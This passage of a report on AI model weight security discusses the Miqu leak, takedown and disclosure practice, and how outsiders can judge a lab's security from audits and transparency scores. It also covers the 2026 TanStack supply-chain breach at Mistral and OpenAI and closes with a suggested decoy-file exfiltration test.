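Leaving a leaked model online is reasonable if it adds little to what people can already download, contains no confidential data, and has spread too far for removal to matter commercially. Miqu met the first condition and probably the third. Outsiders can't judge whether it contains confidential data, because nobody has published what Mistral trained it on. If Miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium, Mistral lost some sales by tolerating it, but a takedown would probably have recovered few of them.

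The strongest reason to act anyway, which the Hugging Face user gave, is that others may be more willing to leak models if leakers face no visible consequences. A lab can address this risk without tracking down every copy, by enforcing its contract with the customer and tightening the terms for the next one.

None of this applies to a model that could help people cause serious harm. Removal still can't recall copies people have already downloaded, but it reduces how many more people get the model and makes it harder to get. Suppose 200 people an hour download a leaked model. If the host removes it after six hours, 1,200 people have it; after three days, 14,400 do. The most determined people will find it elsewhere, but many who might misuse it on impulse, or who lack the skill to search for it, won't.

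If the leaked model is dangerous, the lab should ask every host to remove the files and their derivatives within hours, and repeat the request whenever new copies appear. It should also alert the authorities, who can prepare for misuse the lab cannot prevent. It should avoid jokes and requests for attribution, since both draw attention to the files. The removal requests may disable some innocent projects, as Anthropic's did, but these can be restored in a day or two, which is an acceptable disruption when the model is dangerous.

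### Telling those affected

The lab should first tell the customer whose copy leaked, because that customer may be able to stop further copying. It should then tell other customers who hold the same model whether the leak exposed any of their data and whether they should change logins or delete old files. A lab covered by the EU Code also has to tell the AI Office within the Code's five-day deadline, even if it isn't yet sure of the leak's source.

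A public statement can be short. Anthropic's statement on the Claude Code leak gave the cause, said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed, and promised measures to prevent a repeat. Mensch's post gave the cause and the age of the model but didn't mention any new safeguards. That was probably the most important omission for Mistral's other early-access customers, who had trusted the company with their plans and perhaps their data.

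## Judging a smaller lab's security from outside

Customers, investors and journalists judging a lab after a leak can't inspect its network. They have to rely on contracts, auditors' reports, published commitments and the record of past incidents. These can establish a few useful facts, as long as the reader separates claims that somebody has checked from those the lab merely asserts.

### What to ask for

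An outsider should start with one model and ask about every kind of copy, because a statement about "our security" may cover the service that customers use and leave out the machines where researchers train the next model. The main documents to request are these:

| Document | What it can show | What counts against the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework or security policy | Which attackers the lab means to stop, and for which models | It names no attacker, or has no date |
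| SOC 2 report | Whether routine controls worked over several months | The scope leaves out research storage, or the auditor found lapses in access control |
| ISO 27001 certificate and list of controls | Whether the lab manages security systematically | The scope leaves out the teams that train models |
| Summary of the latest penetration test | Whether hired attackers reached the weights | Nobody asked them to try |
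| Terms for customers who hold weights | What the lab demands of those customers | No duty to report leaks or delete copies |
| Incident notices | How fully the lab reports bad news | Important facts appear only in the press |

It also helps to ask how many people and programs can read the weights, and how many other organizations hold a readable copy. A lab that keeps a register of its copies can answer within about a day, so a lab that needs three weeks probably doesn't keep one.

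A lab can produce a respectable framework without making any decisions about security. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, published an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU Code (METR, 2025). Anyone may copy it, and it includes placeholder sections for a lab to fill in. A framework that repeats the example's wording and gives no numbers, names or dates is little evidence of what the lab does.

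The reader can mark each security measure as shown, claimed or unknown. A measure is shown if someone independent has checked it or if the public document is itself the measure, as with a contract clause. It is claimed if only the lab vouches for it. Different readers may mark the same measure differently, since a bank can often read an auditor's report under a confidentiality agreement and a journalist usually can't.

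### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 test

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its own system and chooses the controls. The report must cover security, and the company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

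Auditors test many controls by sampling, which works well for finding sloppy routines but is likely to miss a single theft. Suppose a lab exported weights 500 times in a year and 25 of those exports lacked the required second approval. An auditor who checks 25 exports at random has about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the only improper export was a theft that an employee disguised as routine work, the chance falls to 5 percent.

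ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company decides which parts of the business the certification will cover, assesses its own risks and selects controls. It has to justify leaving out any control on a standard list, which has 93 in the 2022 edition. A certification body then audits the system and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. ISO 27701 covers personal data and has little to do with weights.

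Neither standard corresponds to a RAND level, because neither defines security by the kind of attacker a lab can stop. Suppose a lab lets 40 engineers copy its weights, twice as many as RAND's SL3 allows. An auditor may still find nothing wrong if a manager approved all 40 and somebody reviews the list every quarter. Conversely, a lab of ten people might meet several SL3 measures but have no certificate because it never paid for an audit.

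The certificates are still worth asking for. Auditors check practices such as closing the accounts of people who leave, requiring two-step logins and keeping logs, which matter at RAND's lower security levels. A lab that can't pass a SOC 2 audit would probably struggle to meet SL2.

Mistral AI states in its help center that it complies with SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, and offers the reports on request. A customer should ask for the ISO certificate, because a company can follow the standard without being certified, and read its scope first.

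### Stanford's transparency report on Mistral

In December 2025 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published scores for how much AI developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* covers Mistral Medium 3, a closed model from May 2025, and gives one point or none for each question. These are the ones that bear on weight security:

| Question | What Mistral had disclosed | Score |
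|---|---|---|
| How does the developer prevent theft of the model? | Terms that call weights highly confidential, a watermarking clause, a reference to its Trust Center | 1 |
| Who gets specialized access, such as early access or weights? | Nothing | 0 |
| What were the stages of release? | Mentions of beta customers, but no full list | 0 |
| Does it pay people who report flaws? | A ban on security testing | 1 |
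| How can outsiders report flaws? | The same ban | 1 |
| Will it refrain from suing good-faith researchers? | The same ban | 1 |
| How does it report security incidents? | One past flaw, and a duty on some customers to report leaks | 0 |
| How much computation did the final training run use? | Nothing | 0 |

The point for theft prevention rests on little evidence. Stanford's sample answer lists encrypted storage, keys held in hardware, monitoring of suspicious prompts and monthly audits of staff access. Mistral mostly disclosed what customers must do and how it could trace a leaked copy. A developer can also earn the point by admitting that it has no protection, so the score isn't a grade for security.

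Stanford awarded the three points in the middle of the table because it judged that Mistral's ban on penetration testing makes clear the company has no bug bounty, disclosure policy or protection for researchers. That inference is doubtful for the disclosure policy, since a company can forbid people to probe its systems and still accept reports of flaws they find by accident. The ban itself is a bad sign for security, because it gives researchers who might have found a way to the weights a reason not to look.

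The watermarking clause earned Mistral a second point, on a question about detecting machine-generated content, although the clause is about tracing copies of the model. Adding up the points therefore counts one sentence of the contract twice.

The zeros are more informative. Miqu leaked through the kind of access that the second question covers, and nearly two years later outsiders still couldn't tell how many organizations had such access to a Mistral model. When Mistral announced Medium 3, it invited companies to get in touch about deploying the model in their own environments, so some may well have held the weights. The missing figure for computation matters because the EU's security duties depend on it.

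### What smaller labs promise

Mistral, Cohere and xAI, the developer of Grok, have all signed the security chapter of the EU Code. For any model it covers, each has therefore committed to stopping insiders and well-funded criminals. Their own documents add little to that:

| | Mistral | Cohere | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker or level named | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A "motivated non-state actor" |
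| Limits on who can read weights | Not disclosed | Stricter for unreleased weights, but no number | Not disclosed |
| Duties of customers or partners who hold weights | Guard them like their own secrets, report leaks, accept audits | Secure their own environment, delete copies when the contract ends | Not disclosed |
| Results of outside attempts to take weights | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

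The entry for xAI comes from its August 2025 risk management framework, and Cohere's access limits come from its February 2025 security framework. Both may have changed, particularly at xAI, because in January 2026 California began requiring the largest frontier developers to publish how they secure weights.

xAI's phrase is better than nothing, but it is hard to test. A teenager with a stolen password and a crime syndicate with a budget of €1 million are both motivated and neither works for a state. The EU Code's description, ten experienced professionals working for several months, is much more useful because a lab can hire a team of roughly that kind and see how far it gets.

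Mistral's terms for products on customers' own infrastructure let it audit customers but give them no matching right to inspect Mistral. Its partner terms, effective from May 2026, still ban vulnerability and penetration testing of its products. A customer that wants to test the software before installing it should first get written permission.

### Why silence proves little

A lab may have good reasons to publish nothing about its security. An exact account of its network limits and alarms would help a thief plan, and a small lab may have nobody with time to write a public document. The EU Code also requires little disclosure. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risks, and some models are exempt from this.

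Suppose that half of all small labs have weak security, and that 90 percent of the weak ones and 70 percent of the strong ones publish nothing about their weights. The chance that a silent lab is weak is:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

Public silence about security therefore raises the chance that a lab is weak only from 50 percent to 56, which is hardly worth acting on. A private refusal to answer a customer is more revealing, because a confidentiality agreement removes most of the good reasons for silence. If 60 percent of weak labs refuse and only 10 percent of strong ones do, a refusal raises the chance that the lab is weak to 86 percent. These percentages are invented, but a private refusal would be stronger evidence than public silence under any plausible ones. An outsider in a position to ask should therefore ask, and not infer much from a website.

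### What larger developers claim

Larger developers publish more, though none of it amounts to an independent rating.

| Who, about whom | Date | Level | How they arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about itself | May 2025 | Its own ASL-3 standard | The company's account of its controls |
| Google DeepMind, about its future models | September 2025 | RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do | Recommended targets, not a statement of what is in place |
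| Thiergart, about frontier labs | May 2025 | Mostly between SL2 and SL3 | A personal estimate from contact with the companies |

Even if Anthropic fully meets ASL-3, it may not meet RAND's SL3, because ASL-3 doesn't cover insiders who already have access to weights. The LessWrong post disputing Anthropic's compliance relies on the company's written commitments, not a test of its systems.

Thiergart's estimate is the only one here that compares companies. She gave no criteria and named no company at any level. With so few frontier labs, "most" could mean four or five, so an outsider can't use the estimate to rate any particular lab. It is also well over a year old.

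### Whether size protects

In May 2026 the same attack hit Mistral and the far larger OpenAI, which allows an unusually direct comparison. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, the group exploited weaknesses in how TanStack publishes its packages and released 84 malicious files on 11 May. The wider campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day. The malware collected logins from developers' computers.

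Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* explains that the attackers hijacked TanStack's own build process, so the infected packages had a valid certificate of origin. Even careful developers therefore had reason to trust them.

At OpenAI, the malware reached two employees' devices. *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the company's statement, which acknowledged unauthorized access to a limited set of internal code repositories and activity aimed at stealing credentials. OpenAI said that no user data, production systems or intellectual property had been compromised. Mistral's investigation found one affected developer device, and the attackers published malicious versions of Mistral's software packages. Both companies had intruders on staff devices and then in systems that hold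 code, and both reported that their most important assets were safe.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, did worse. Later that month, it confirmed that a hacker had stolen at least 3,800 internal repositories after one of its developers used a malicious code editor add-on, according to CPO Magazine's *GitHub Hacker Claims Security Breach Involved About 4,000 Internal Repositories*. TeamPCP claimed responsibility for that too. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published the source code for Claude Code through a packaging mistake.

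A large company's size doesn't keep intruders off its employees' computers, and it may make a first break-in more likely. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of installing a particular malicious package. The chance that at least one employee installs it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for a company of n people, or about 10 percent for 100 people, 63 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 5,000.

A larger lab may have a better chance of stopping an intruder after the initial breach, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell. OpenAI's breach sounds slightly more contained than Mistral's, but each company described its own breach, and a statement to customers is not a full investigation. The known cases are also biased toward companies that noticed an attack and disclosed it. A lab of 40 people may have installed the same package in May and never discovered the breach.

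None of these companies reported losing weights. That is mildly reassuring about how they store them, but stolen code and logins can help with a later theft. An intruder who reads the code that loads a model may learn where the weights are and which account can read them. Thiergart also argues that a lab's research secrets are harder to protect than its weights, since a valuable idea can fit in a few lines of code, and that knowing those secrets makes sabotage easier. An outsider should therefore ask whether a login stolen from a developer's laptop would give access to the weights and, if not, what would prevent it.

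### Mistral's account of its 2026 breach

Mistral's handling of the May attack is the best public evidence of how it reports bad news. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) appeared on 12 May, within hours of the malicious packages being removed. The notice is useful because it lists the affected versions, explains how to find the malware and tells customers which passwords and keys to replace. It states that there was "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure", and Mistral closed the investigation two days later.

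Mistral confirmed to reporters that the attackers had compromised a system for managing code, but not its core repositories, hosted services, user data or research environments, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. This may be consistent with the advisory if Mistral doesn't count that system as "global infrastructure", but a customer who read only the advisory would not have learned that the system was compromised.

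TeamPCP claimed to have about 450 private repositories, totaling five gigabytes, and offered them for $25,000. Clubic lists some of the file names, which refer to internal tools for running and adapting models. One, "pfizer-rfp-2025", suggests a document about a bid to the drug company Pfizer. Mistral's spokesperson said the attackers had reached only non-critical repositories. File names in a criminal's advertisement prove little, but if that one is genuine, Pfizer might consider the file critical.

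At four bits per weight, the five gigabytes the attackers said they took could hold at most about 10 billion weights. Even the smallest leaked Miqu file is five times as large as that download. So if the attackers described the stolen data correctly, it could have included a small model but not a large one.

On 17 September 2026, somebody again advertised Mistral source code on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported the next day that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) notes that the code on sale looks a lot like May's leak. The obvious test is to look for changes made to the code after 12 May. If the sample contains such changes and they match Mistral's private records, that would mean someone had got in again or had never lost access. If everything in the sample is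 older, a resale is more likely, though the seller could be holding back newer files.

Mistral AI's public *Security advisories* list, which had two entries for 2026, covers flaws and events that can require customers to review something or take action. A theft of weights might not require customers to do anything, so the absence of an entry is not evidence that no theft has happened.

### Mistral, measure by measure

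The table applies the three marks to what the public can find out about Mistral in late 2026. A customer with access to the auditors' reports could probably improve a few of the marks.

| Measure | Public evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A named attacker to defend against | Mistral signed the EU Code but doesn't appear to have published a framework or Security Goal | Claimed in general terms |
| Routine security controls | Mistral's statement on SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Claimed |
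| A register of all copies | None | Unknown |
| Few people able to read the weights | None | Unknown |
| Two-person approval for exports | None | Unknown |
| Limits on outgoing data | None | Unknown |
| Attempts by outside testers to take the weights | None | Unknown |
| Contractual duty on customers to protect weights and report leaks | Published terms | Shown, but not whether customers comply |
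| Destruction of copies when a contract ends | Published partner terms | Shown as a duty |
| Watermarks in customers' copies | A clause in the partner terms | Claimed |
| Encrypted weights on customers' machines | None | Unknown |
| Prompt notice of incidents | The advisory of May 2026 | Shown once, with an important omission |
| Research systems unaffected in May 2026 | Mistral's statement to reporters | Claimed |

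This evidence isn't enough to assign Mistral a RAND security level. Nearly all the measures that would decide between SL2 and SL3 are unknown, and the known ones concern customers. This is still an improvement on the Miqu affair, when outsiders had no contract to read. The breach in May weakens any broad claim that Mistral can keep professional criminals out, but it doesn't establish how well Mistral protects its weights, because nobody has shown that the criminals got near them.

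A large customer could fill several of the gaps before signing. It could ask for the scope of the SOC 2 report and the number of people who can read the weights of the model it is buying. It could also ask Mistral to store a file of random numbers, as large as the model, in the same place and under the same rules as the weights. A hired tester with an ordinary employee's laptop and login would then try to get the file out. The test puts no real weights at risk. If the tester succeeds and nobody at Mistral contacts them, the customer will have learned more than it could from any certificate.
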